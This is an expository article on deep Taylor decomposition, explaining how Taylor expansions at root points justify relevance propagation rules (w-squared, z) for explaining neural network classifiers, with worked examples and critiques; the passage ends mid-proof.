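# Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification for relevance propagation rules

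## Relevance scores, propagation rules and Taylor expansions

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is a theory about how to explain a neural network's output. It is usually applied to image classifiers. For example, a network takes in the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a score for "cat", and a user wants to know how much each pixel contributed to that score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proposed to answer this with the first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation of a curve taught in introductory calculus. They apply one expansion at every neuron and pass the results backwards through the network to the pixels.

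A pixel's relevance is a score for how much of the network's output is attributed to that pixel. Neurons inside the network have relevances too. The pixels' relevances form a heatmap with the same dimensions as the photograph, so software can display it as an image, with the relevant regions in a warm colour.

### Neurons and propagation rules

A network of the kind that DTD addresses consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Neuron $j$ receives a number $x_i$ from each neuron or pixel $i$ in the layer below and multiplies it by a weight $w_{ij}$. It adds up the products, adds a constant $b_j$ called the bias, and outputs the total if that is positive and zero if it is not:

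$$x_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The output $x_j$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron with this cut-off at zero is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and the cut-off is its only nonlinearity. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and a bias of −1 turns the inputs 2 and 1 into the sum 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so its activation is 4. For the inputs 0 and 1, the sum is −2, so its activation is zero.

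Now suppose that neuron $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$. A propagation rule is a formula that divides $R_j$ among the neurons that feed $j$. The rules of DTD share one form:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The quantity $q_{ij}$ determines how much of neuron $j$'s relevance goes to input $i$. The fraction expresses $q_{ij}$ as a share of the total over all inputs to $j$, and the outer sum adds up the relevance that $i$ receives from every neuron it feeds. The procedure starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is the score for "cat", and repeats the division layer by layer down to the pixels. The fractions for each $j$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer as long as no denominator is zero.

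The division of relevance then depends on $q_{ij}$. Let the neuron from the example have relevance 4, equal to its activation. If $q_{ij}$ is input times weight, its two values are 6 and −1, the shares are 6/5 and −1/5, and the inputs receive 4.8 and −0.8. If $q_{ij}$ is the squared weight, the values are 9 and 1, and the inputs receive 3.6 and 0.4. Both choices distribute exactly 4, but the second input counts against the result only under the first, and the general formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

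The idea of propagating relevance in this way is slightly older than DTD and comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) deliberately introduced LRP as a set of constraints rather than as a single algorithm. The relevances in every layer must sum to the network's output, and each neuron must pass down as much relevance as it receives. Many rules meet these constraints, including some poor ones, as the same paper shows with a classifier that adds up one term per input. Dividing its score in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives the right total, but it also gives every input the same sign as the score, so no pixel in a picture classified as a cat could count as evidence against that class.

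Bach and colleagues preferred to divide relevance in proportion to input times weight, because a neuron adds up these products when the network makes its prediction. Small denominators make that rule unstable, so they offered variants, the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, with parameters for the user to set. In practice, people set them so that the heatmaps looked good. Montavon and colleagues, all five of whom had also worked on the original LRP paper, acknowledged that the choice among the possible rules had been "mainly heuristic" and lacked a strong theoretical justification.

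That earlier paper already contained a Taylor expansion, as a separate way of getting a heatmap. It treated propagation and Taylor expansion as different in kind, since propagation needs only the image while a Taylor expansion needs a second point to compare it with. DTD is an attempt to bring them together by using the expansion to justify the propagation rule.

### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

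Montavon and colleagues first state their requirements for a heatmap, before deriving anything. They consider a non-negative function $f$, where $f(x) = 0$ means that the object is absent from the image $x$ and a larger value means that more of the object is present or that its presence is more certain. The symbol $R_p(x)$ denotes the relevance of pixel $p$.

- A heatmap is **conservative** if its relevances sum to the output, $\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x)$, for every image.
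- It is **positive** if no relevance is negative, $R_p(x) \ge 0$, for every image and every pixel.
- It is **consistent** if it is both conservative and positive.

If the network finds no cat, a consistent heatmap must be blank, because non-negative numbers sum to zero only if each is zero. Neither conservation nor non-negativity guarantees this alone. For example, a heatmap that is only conservative could have strong positive and negative patches that cancel.

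Positivity is the more debatable of the two requirements. It assumes that the model contains no contradictory evidence, meaning no pixel that lowers the score. LRP began with the opposite convention, in which negative relevance marks evidence against the class. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later account by Samek, Arras and colleagues, again including Montavon, lists a meaningful sign among the desired properties of an explanation. In the small example above, splitting relevance in proportion to squared weights satisfies positivity, while splitting it in proportion to input times weight does not. Whether this favours squared weights depends on which convention one accepts.

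Consistency also excludes very few heatmaps. A heatmap that spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, whatever the image shows, is consistent, and so is one that assigns the entire score to the first pixel. Montavon and colleagues give both examples and conclude that nobody can write down all the properties that make a heatmap meaningful. They instead let a mathematical model determine the remaining properties implicitly. They choose a principled procedure, check that its results are consistent, and accept the heatmap it produces, so whether the heatmap is meaningful depends heavily on the procedure.

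### Taylor expansions and root points

For a function of one variable, the first-order Taylor expansion at a reference point $\tilde{x}$ is

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + f'(\tilde{x})\,(x - \tilde{x}) + \varepsilon$$

The expansion approximates $f(x)$ by taking the value at the reference point and adding the slope there times the distance to $x$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the difference between $f(x)$ and this linear approximation. For a smooth function, $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, so a nearby reference point is normally better.

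A root point is a reference point $\tilde{x}$ chosen so that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$. The first term of the expansion then drops out, so $f(x)$ equals the first-order term, slope times distance, plus the remainder. For example, let $f(x) = x^2 - 1$ and $x = 2$, so that $f(x) = 3$. At the root 1, the slope is 2 and the distance is 1, so the first-order term is 2 and the remainder is 1. At the root −1, the slope is −2 and the distance is 3, so the first-order term is −6 and the remainder is 9. Both expansions are correct, but the second is useless as an explanation of why the value is 3, and its first-order term has the wrong sign.

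With several variables, such as the pixels of an image, the slope becomes a gradient with one partial derivative per variable, and the first-order part becomes a sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_p \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{x=\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)}_{R_p(x)} + \varepsilon \qquad \text{with } f(\tilde{x}) = 0$$

Each term of the sum belongs to a single pixel, and Taylor-based methods use that term as the pixel's relevance. The term is large if the function is sensitive to the pixel at the root point and the pixel's value differs substantially between the root point and the actual image. A pixel with the same value in both has zero relevance.

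The root point thus serves as a neutral comparison. Montavon and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a building and a copy that blurs the building but keeps the trees and sky. The two pictures differ only at the building, so the building's pixels receive the relevance. They look for a root point that removes the object but otherwise stays as close to the image as possible. In the original LRP paper, a root had a somewhat different meaning. The classifier could also output negative scores, and a score of zero marked the boundary between "cat" and "no cat", where the classification was most uncertain.

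A linear function equals its first-order Taylor expansion, so the remainder is zero whichever root is chosen. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the origin is a root, and expanding there gives input $i$ the relevance $w_i x_i$. Samek and colleagues treat these scores as the standard explanation of a linear model.

Even for a linear function, whose first-order Taylor expansion is exact, the relevances depend on the choice of root. Consider $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ at the point (2, 1), where the score is 3. Every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ is a root. Expanding at the origin assigns relevances of 2 and 1. The nearest root, (0.5, −0.5), assigns 1.5 to each input, while the root (−1, 1) assigns 3 to the first input and 0 to the second. All three expansions are exact, and all three heatmaps are consistent.

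For functions with stronger curvature, the problem is the remainder. Samek and colleagues mention the product $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, in which the two variables matter only jointly. Both partial derivatives are zero at the origin, which is a root, so an expansion there gives neither variable any relevance and leaves the full value in the remainder. Montavon and colleagues leave out the higher-order terms because most of them involve several pixels at once, and there is no obvious way to split such a term between pixels. The resulting heatmap is conservative only where the remainder is zero.

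### Linear regions and gradient×input

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, because each neuron is linear as long as its input stays on one side of its cut-off. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022), a critique of the theory, defines the linear region of an input $x$ as the set of points that have the same gradient as $x$ and can be reached from $x$ without passing through a point with a different gradient. The first-order expansion is exact inside that region. Outside it, the gradient may be quite different, and the error has no general bound.

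Sometimes no root of a network's function gives an exact first-order expansion. For example, the network $f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1)$ has one input and two neurons, and its output at $x = 2$ is 3. Its slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 2 beyond 1. The nearest root is at 0, where the slope just to the right gives a first-order term of 1 × 2 = 2, one less than the output. A reference point in the same linear region as $x$ would make the expansion exact, but that region contains no root because the output is greater than 1 everywhere in it.

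One simple attribution method avoids the search for a root altogether. Gradient×input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, with the derivative taken at the image itself:

$$R_p(x) = x_p \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(x)$$

For a linear model without a bias, gradient×input is again $w_i x_i$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that the products still sum exactly to the output for a ReLU network without biases, so the method is conservative there, though not positive. In such a network, gradient×input can also be derived from a Taylor expansion. Dimming an image by a constant factor leaves it in the same linear region, so the reference point can move along the line from the image towards the origin. As it does, the output at the reference point approaches zero and the first-order terms approach gradient×input.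 Samek and colleagues give this argument but object that such a reference point is usually far from the image, which they say causes spurious negative relevances.

Gradient×input is a useful baseline because it takes only one gradient computation and requires no theory of propagation. Although LRP's original rule works layer by layer, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that, for networks with piecewise linear activations, it gives the same scores as gradient×input once biases are included in the calculation. A theory of propagation rules therefore has to provide something that gradient×input does not.

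Supporters of DTD think that it justifies the LRP rules. Samek and colleagues write that the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined" when they are derived using root points, and that users can design a rule for each type of layer by deciding where its root point should lie. Holzinger and colleagues, whom Sixt and Landgraf quote, went further and counted the theoretical underpinning among the reasons to call LRP trustworthy. Sixt and Landgraf dispute that the theory can support these claims. The dispute has some practical urgency because people still pick the rules by hand. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs a justification.

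Checking that a rule is conservative or positive takes a few lines of algebra and no Taylor expansion. To justify a rule, a derivation from Taylor's theorem must therefore give a reason for dividing relevance in one way when other ways pass the same checks. It may provide that reason, or it may only replace the heuristic choice of a rule with a heuristic choice of root point.

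## From one expansion of the whole network to one per neuron

The simplest way to apply Taylor's theorem to a classifier is to expand the whole network once, at a root point of $f$. Montavon and colleagues call this Taylor decomposition. They rejected it for deep networks and replaced it with DTD, so the problems with Taylor decomposition are a large part of the case for DTD.

Montavon and colleagues trace the single expansion to the Oaxaca decomposition, which economists use to split the gap between two groups' average outcomes, such as wages, into parts. Suppose each year of schooling adds 1.50 euros to the hourly wage, and one group has two more years of it on average. Schooling then accounts for 3 euros of the gap. Like a Taylor-based relevance, this is a slope times a difference from a reference point, which here is the other group. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*,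 showed that the Oaxaca decomposition is a first-order Taylor expansion and used this to extend it to nonlinear models. They also pointed out that a nonlinear model leaves a remainder unless the economist picks an ad hoc or tautological basis for the decomposition.

An economist who compares two groups already has a reference point. Someone who wants to explain a single photograph has to find one.

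### The search for the nearest root

Montavon and colleagues look for the root that is closest to the image $x$:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X}$$

Here $\xi$ is a candidate image and $\mathcal{X}$ is the input domain, the set of possible input images. A close root should keep the remainder small. The nearest root also makes the relevances non-negative if $f$ is smooth and every real-valued input is possible. The shortest line from $x$ to the surface $f = 0$ meets it at a right angle, so the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ points the same way as the gradient at the root. The two therefore have the same sign at every pixel, so their product cannot be negative.

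However, a smooth function that never falls below zero has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, so expanding it at a root makes every relevance zero. Montavon and colleagues therefore claim positivity for a smoothed version of the ReLU, which dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and so has a nonzero gradient at its root.

The search is slow because each step requires another evaluation of the network and its gradient. It can also end at the wrong root, because the problem is generally not convex. For example, a one-input network with three ReLU neurons can have an output that rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 4 at $x = 4$, drops back to 0 at $x = 5$, and is zero everywhere else. A search that moves downhill from $x = 3$ ends at the root $x = 0$, three units away, and misses the root $x = 5$, which is two units away but on the far side of the peak.

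In this example, the nearest root, 5, gives a worse expansion than the root at 0. The slope next to 5 is −4 and the input minus the root is 3 − 5 = −2, so the first-order term is 8, although the output is 3. The expansion at 0 gives exactly 3. A nearby root limits the remainder if the function is smooth, but a ReLU network can have a kink between the image and the root even when the root is close.

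Bach and colleagues had suggested a more practical way to search for roots when the classifier can also output negative scores. The user takes other images whose scores have the opposite sign to that of $x$ and draws a line from $x$ to each. If the classifier is continuous, its score is zero somewhere on each line, and the user can locate that point by repeatedly narrowing the interval. The user can then keep the root with the smallest remainder or average over several good ones. This method finds roots reliably, but they need not be close to $x$.

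In large networks, the nearest roots also often look exactly like the original image, a problem that a better search would only make worse. These roots are adversarial examples, images with imperceptible changes that make the network score them very differently. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ shows the building when the root point is the blurred copy of the building photograph, but with an adversarial example it is faint noise that doesn't show which object the network detected.

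Samek and colleagues add that a high-dimensional input space contains many reachable roots, but few are meaningful. If a reference image is even slightly unlike natural images, the network may respond to it in unintended ways. They also blame shattered gradients, meaning that the gradient of a deep network becomes very noisy. A Taylor expansion uses the gradient at a single point, so the noise carries over into the heatmap.

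Sixt and Landgraf think the more general problem is the size of the network's linear regions. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, so the region around $x$ in which the expansion is exact can be tiny. This also matters for DTD, because expanding smaller functions might remove the noise and slow searches but does not change the network's linear regions.

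### Sensitivity analysis as an expansion next to the image

One way to avoid the search is to give up on roots. Sensitivity analysis, an older method, scores each pixel by the squared derivative of the output with respect to it, $(\partial f/\partial x_p)^2$, evaluated at the image itself. Montavon and colleagues show that this is a Taylor expansion too, at a point a tiny step away from $x$ in the direction in which $f$ falls fastest:

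$$\xi = x - \delta\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad \delta \text{ small}$$

Over such a short distance $f$ is linear and its gradient constant, so there is no remainder. The difference $x_p - \xi_p$ equals $\delta\, \partial f/\partial x_p$, and multiplying it by the derivative gives

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_p \delta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

The terms of the sum are never negative and equal the sensitivity scores up to the constant factor $\delta$. But $\xi$ is not a root, so $f(\xi)$ remains and contains almost all of the output.

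The neuron with weights 3 and −1, bias −1 and inputs 2 and 1 has an output of 4 and a gradient of (3, −1). With $\delta = 0.01$, the reference point is (1.97, 1.01), where the output is 3.9. The first-order terms are 0.09 and 0.01, so the expansion distributes only 0.1 of the output and leaves 3.9 unexplained. Rescaling the scores to sum to 4 would make them look conservative, but they would still describe only the slope.

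For a single neuron, one can take a longer step. With $\delta = 0.4$, the reference point is (0.8, 1.4), which is a root, and the terms are 3.6 and 0.4. They now sum to the output because the neuron is linear all the way to that root. In a deep network, the same step would usually cross into other linear regions before reaching a root.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car, while a decomposition of $f(x)$ should show what makes it a car. Bach and colleagues raise the related objection that the gradient at $x$ need not point towards a nearby root and may lead to a local optimum where the classification is still the same.

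*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) gives a case where the difference matters in practice. Suppose a model scores how unusual a data point is by its distance from a typical example. The gradient has the same length at every distance, so sensitivity analysis cannot distinguish a mild outlier from an extreme one. If a point lies between two clusters of normal data, at a local maximum of the outlier score, the gradient is zero, so every variable gets a score of zero even though the point is anomalous.

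Montavon and colleagues tested both shortcuts on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a network to output 100 if one digit was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. For Taylor decomposition, they settled for the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value. In a network with one layer of 400 hidden neurons, sensitivity analysis put considerable relevance on the border of the image, which contains no information. The nearest-root heatmaps were more selective but left out a large fraction of the output. Since less than a tenth of the output was left at the chosen point, most of the missing relevance must be in the remainder of the Taylor expansion. In a later test with two such layers, the nearest-root method also put some relevance on the wrong digit.

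These tests support the complaint about lost relevance, which could be measured by comparing sums. They provide less evidence about which heatmaps are right, since that was judged by looking at where the relevance fell.

### One expansion per neuron

DTD applies the same expansion to much smaller functions. Suppose that the relevances of one layer are already available, and take a neuron $j$ in it with relevance $R_j$. DTD treats $R_j$ as a function of the activations $x_i$ in the layer below. It then picks a root point $\{\tilde{x}_i\}^{(j)}$, a set of values for those activations at which $R_j$ would be zero, and expands $R_j$ there:

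$$R_j = \sum_i \underbrace{\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\{\tilde{x}_i\}^{(j)}} \big(x_i - \tilde{x}_i^{(j)}\big)}_{R_{ij}} +\ \varepsilon_j$$

The term $R_{ij}$ is the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$. As in the general propagation rule, neuron $i$'s own relevance is the sum over all the neurons it feeds:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{ij}$$

DTD then treats each $R_i$ as a function of the activations in the layer below and repeats the two steps until it reaches the pixels. DTD expands a neuron's relevance, which may be a different function from its activation.

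The superscript $(j)$ means that every neuron has its own root point. Montavon and colleagues' first version of the recursion, from 2015, used one root for the summed relevance of the whole layer and introduced separate roots only in the worked example. The published 2017 version uses separate roots from the start. Separate roots are easier to find because two neurons may have no root in common. For example, $\max(0, x - 1)$ is zero only for $x \le 1$ and $\max(0, 4 - x)$ only for $x \ge 4$, so no value of $x$ makes both zero.

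If each of these small expansions is conservative, the heatmap is too. Suppose that the remainders are zero, so that the shares $R_{ij}$ of each neuron $j$ sum to $R_j$. Changing the order of summation gives

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j R_{ij} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{ij} = \sum_j R_j$$

Total relevance is therefore the same in any two neighbouring layers, so it is the same at the pixels as at the output. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current into each node equals the current out of it, so the same holds for the whole circuit. If the remainders are not zero, each layer loses the sum of its $\varepsilon_j$, and the output differs from the heatmap's total by the sum of all the remainders in the network.

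Positivity carries over in the same way. Each $R_i$ is a sum of shares $R_{ij}$, so if no share is negative, no $R_i$ is negative. If this holds at every layer, the heatmap has no negative relevances. A recursion whose local expansions are all consistent therefore produces a consistent heatmap.

### Divide and conquer

Expanding neuron by neuron should give a better explanation as well as an easier calculation. Montavon and colleagues write that they were inspired by "the divide-and-conquer paradigm", which breaks a hard problem into easier ones. They argue that a deep network has already broken its function into simpler subfunctions, either because of how its neurons connect or as a result of training. In a cat detector, for example, the top layer only requires deciding which neurons are relevant to "cat", which is easier than deciding which pixels are. Further down, the relevance is already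 on neurons that respond to the part of the image with the cat, and each neuron's relevance only has to be divided among a few neighbouring pixels.

This is plausible for a network that has learned such features, but Montavon and colleagues say only that a successfully trained network is likely to have them. In a short workshop summary, *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) claim less. They take the Taylor expansion to be correct for a single neuron and extrapolate from there to deeper networks, constraining the inputs and adding layers while trying to deviate from the original method as little as possible.

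Sixt and Landgraf call the divide-and-conquer argument vague. They object that nobody has given a set of axioms that only DTD satisfies, as exists for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Without such axioms, divide and conquer is only an incomplete analogy. A sorting algorithm that splits a list in two comes with a proof that merging the sorted halves gives a sorted list. The corresponding proof for DTD covers only the sum and the sign of the relevances, and these are also correct in a uniform heatmap.

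Montavon and colleagues also compare DTD to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes a network's gradient layer by layer. The chain rule guarantees that backpropagation's local derivatives combine into the derivative of the whole network. Montavon and colleagues prove no similar theorem for relevances, and a heatmap built from many separate root points need not match the first-order terms of any single expansion of $f$. This does not make the recursion wrong, but Taylor's theorem justifies at most the individual steps, not chaining them together.

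### What a neuron's relevance depends on

The recursion also assumes that $R_j$ is a known function of the activations below neuron $j$. Otherwise there is nothing to differentiate and no way to look for a root. This assumption is easy to overlook because a neuron's activation is always such a function. Its relevance, however, also depends on the layers above.

For example, suppose two neurons with activations 4 and 2 feed an upper neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −3. The upper neuron's activation is 3. If its relevance equals its activation and a rule divides that relevance in proportion to input times weight, the two lower neurons receive 2 and 1. If the second neuron's activation rises to 4, the upper neuron's activation and relevance rise to 5, and each lower neuron receives 2.5. The first neuron's relevance has changed from 2 to 2.5, although its own activation is still 4.

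Montavon and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and consider it necessary, since a neuron's relevance depends on its context as well as its input. When they introduce the recursion, they nevertheless assume that they can decompose $R_j$ entirely in terms of the activations below it. For deep networks, they later supply relevance models, which are simple functions used in place of the unknown one. These models are unnecessary in a network with only one layer of ReLUs.

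### The detection-pooling network

Montavon and colleagues work through such a network, which they call a detection-pooling network. Its hidden neurons, the detection layer, are ordinary ReLUs, and its output neuron $k$ adds up their activations:

$$x_k = \sum_j x_j$$

Deep Taylor decomposition requires every bias $b_j$ to be zero or negative. An input of all zeros then gives an output of zero, so the network has at least one root.

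The recursion starts by setting the output neuron's relevance equal to its activation, which makes it a known function of the detection layer:

$$R_k = \sum_j x_j$$

This function is linear with a slope of 1 in each activation, so expanding it at a root $\{\tilde{x}_j\}$ gives neuron $j$ the relevance $x_j - \tilde{x}_j$. Any point whose coordinates sum to zero is a root, and expanding at the nearest one divides the output equally among the neurons, whatever their activations are. For two detection neurons with activations 4 and 2, the nearest root is (1, −1), and each neuron receives 3.

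Montavon and colleagues exclude that root because the detection layer could never produce it. A ReLU does not output negative numbers, so they only admit roots with $\tilde{x}_j \ge 0$ for every $j$. The only root that meets this condition is the origin. Expanding there gives

$$R_j = x_j$$

In the example, the two neurons receive 4 and 2. These relevances are non-negative and sum to the output, so this step is consistent.

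Here the input domain fully determines the root. This case is unusually easy, though, and hardly requires Taylor's theorem. If a function is already a sum of terms that each depend on one variable, each term can serve as the relevance of its variable. Montavon and colleagues call this a natural decomposition. The pooled sum has this form, so a natural decomposition also gives $R_j = x_j$.

The result matters because of what it allows at the next layer. Since each detection neuron's relevance equals its activation, it is a known function of the network's inputs:

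$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) can expand this function again to reach the pixels. The function usually has many admissible roots, and the direction of the root search determines how DTD divides the relevance among the inputs.

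## How root points give the w-squared, z and z-plus rules

To pass a detection neuron's relevance down to the inputs, DTD needs a root of the function $R_j = \max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, where the bias $b_j$ is zero or negative. Montavon and colleagues find one by moving in a straight line from the data point until the function reaches zero.

For example, a neuron with inputs $x = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$, weights $w = (2,\ -1,\ 1)$ and bias −0.5 has a weighted sum of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, so its activation and relevance are both 1.5. The second input is inhibitory, because its weight is negative and raising it lowers the activation. The w-squared, z and z-plus rules all distribute the same 1.5, but they assign different amounts to this input.

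### The search-direction formula

An inactive neuron needs no search. Its relevance is zero, so the data point is already a root, and the neuron passes nothing down.

For an active neuron, the weighted sum is positive at $x$ and has to fall to zero. The points where it is exactly zero form a hyperplane, which for three inputs is an ordinary plane:

$$\sum_i \tilde{x}_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$$

For the example neuron, this is the plane $2\tilde{x}_1 - \tilde{x}_2 + \tilde{x}_3 = 0.5$. Points on the side of the plane where the ReLU outputs zero are also roots, but the function is flat there, so expanding around them gives no input any relevance. The useful roots are therefore on the plane.

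The search direction $v^{(j)}$ is a vector with one component per input. Moving along it from $x$ leads to the points

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(j)} = x_i + t\, v_i^{(j)}$$

where the number $t$ sets how far to go. Inserting this into the equation of the hyperplane and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = -\frac{R_j}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}$$

The numerator is the weighted sum at $x$, bias included, which equals $R_j$ because the neuron is active. The difference between the data point and the root is therefore

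$$x_i - \tilde{x}_i^{(j)} = \frac{v_i^{(j)}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A first-order term is this difference times the slope, which is $w_{ij}$. Adding up the terms that input $i$ receives from all the neurons it feeds gives the search-direction formula:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

This is the general propagation rule with $q_{ij} = v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}$.

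The root lies exactly on the ReLU's kink, where the slope is $w_{ij}$ on one side and zero on the other. Sixt and Landgraf, who reproduce this derivation in their critique, state explicitly that one must take the slope from the active side. In their workshop summary, Montavon and colleagues avoid the kink by placing the root just inside the active region, where the output is nearly zero. If the root search for the example neuron stops at an output of 0.01, the first-order terms sum to 1.49. As the point approaches the plane, these terms approach the values in the formula. The neuron is linear from $x$ to the plane, so the remainder is zero.

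Only the direction of $v$ matters, because multiplying $v$ by a nonzero constant divides $t$ by the same constant and leaves the root unchanged. The bias shifts the root and changes $R_j$, but for a fixed direction it doesn't change the shares. Each neuron's shares sum to one, so every direction conserves relevance unless $\sum_i v_i^{(j)} w_{ij} = 0$, in which case the line is parallel to the hyperplane and never meets it.

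Moving from $x$ to the root lowers the example neuron's output from 1.5 to 0, and in the formula an input's relevance is the part of this fall that comes from changing that input. An input that stays the same has zero relevance, and an input whose change alone would raise the output has negative relevance. A search direction therefore gives no negative relevance if no input's change alone would raise the output.

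*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar result using a different branch of mathematics. It starts from a reference, which assigns each connection a number taken from the network's forward pass. It proves that exactly one admissible way of passing relevance back has zero relative entropy to the reference, meaning that it divides relevance in the same proportions. Choosing a rule therefore becomes choosing a reference, much as the search-direction formula turns it into choosing a direction.

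Montavon and colleagues derive each of their rules in three steps:

1. Choose a line or segment that starts at the data point.
2. Check that it stays inside the input domain and contains a root.
3. Insert its direction into the formula.

Step 3 is mechanical, so any justification for a rule has to come from steps 1 and 2.

### The w-squared rule

When the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root. The line to that root runs along the gradient, which for an active neuron is the weight vector, so step 1 sets $v_i^{(j)} = w_{ij}$.

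Step 2 is trivial here. The line cannot leave a domain that contains every real-valued point, and it meets the hyperplane as long as at least one weight is not zero. Inserting the direction into the formula gives the w-squared rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

The example neuron's squared weights are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6, so $t = -1.5/6 = -0.25$. The root is

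$$\tilde{x} = (1 - 0.5,\ \ 0.5 + 0.25,\ \ 0.5 - 0.25) = (0.5,\ 0.75,\ 0.25)$$

The weighted sum at this point is 1 − 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, as required. The relevances are (1, 0.25, 0.25), which sum to 1.5.

The shares do not depend on the input values, so this neuron divides its relevance in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1 for every image that activates it. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their rule resembles older methods that rank a network's input variables by the absolute size of the weights. They reply that $R_j$ depends on the image, so each image still gets its own heatmap. In their workshop summary, they describe the result for one neuron as sensitivity times saliency, meaning the squared slope for each input multiplied by the neuron's activation.

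Since the shares ignore the input values, even an input of zero can receive relevance. If the example neuron's third input were 0 instead of 0.5, the activation would be 1, and the third input would still receive a relevance of 1/6. The nearest root would have $\tilde{x}_3 = -1/6$. This is acceptable if inputs can be negative, since zero is then a value like any other. But if the inputs are the activations of other ReLUs, they can't be negative, so no image can produce that root.

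The rule is still in use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of agents that act on images, applies it to the first layer of the agents' networks. Under Montavon and colleagues' own scheme, that layer would use the z-B rule, which they derived for inputs with a minimum and maximum value, such as pixels.

### The z rule

The z rule, LRP's original rule, divides relevance in proportion to input times weight. Montavon and colleagues show that the search-direction formula can produce it too. For step 1, they choose the segment from the data point to the origin, so $v_i^{(j)} = x_i$. Moving along this segment toward the origin shrinks all inputs by the same factor.

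Moving towards the origin cannot make a non-negative input negative. It also cannot take a pixel out of its admissible range if that range includes zero. The segment therefore stays inside all the input domains that Montavon and colleagues consider. It contains a root because the neuron's relevance at the origin is $\max(0, b_j)$, which is zero if $b_j \le 0$. This is the point at which the derivation depends on the constraint on the biases. The result is

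$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For the example neuron, the products of input and weight are 2, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2. Hence $t = -1.5/2 = -0.75$, and the root is a quarter of the data point:

$$\tilde{x} = (0.25,\ 0.125,\ 0.125)$$

The weighted sum there is 0.5 − 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0. The relevances are (1.5, −0.375, 0.375), which again sum to 1.5.

Without the constraint, step 2 can fail. With a bias of +1, the example neuron would have an activation of 3, and its output at the origin would be 1. The line from $x$ would have to continue past the origin to reach a root at (−0.5, −0.25, −0.25). The formula would still return three numbers that sum to 3, so the calculation would not show that the root was outside a non-negative domain.

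Sixt and Landgraf instead describe the z rule as an expansion at the origin, which they note is not a valid root in general. They also object to the bias constraint, because a neuron with a negative bias has zero gradient at the origin. The two descriptions agree if the bias is zero, but they differ for the example neuron. Taking the active slopes at the origin gives 2, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2 instead of 1.5. These are the gradient×input scores, and the z rule's relevances are three quarters of them.

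The missing −0.5 is the bias. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, treat it as an extra input with a constant activation of 1. This input receives a relevance of −0.5, the other inputs keep their gradient×input scores, and the total is 1.5. With this convention, they give a short proof that the z rule is equivalent to gradient×input, including in networks with max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of their inputs.

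The proof works down through the layers. Suppose that every neuron in one layer has relevance $R_j = x_j\, \partial f / \partial x_j$, its activation times the derivative of the output. With the bias included, the denominator of the z rule is the neuron's weighted sum, which equals $x_j$ if the neuron is active. The two factors $x_j$ cancel:

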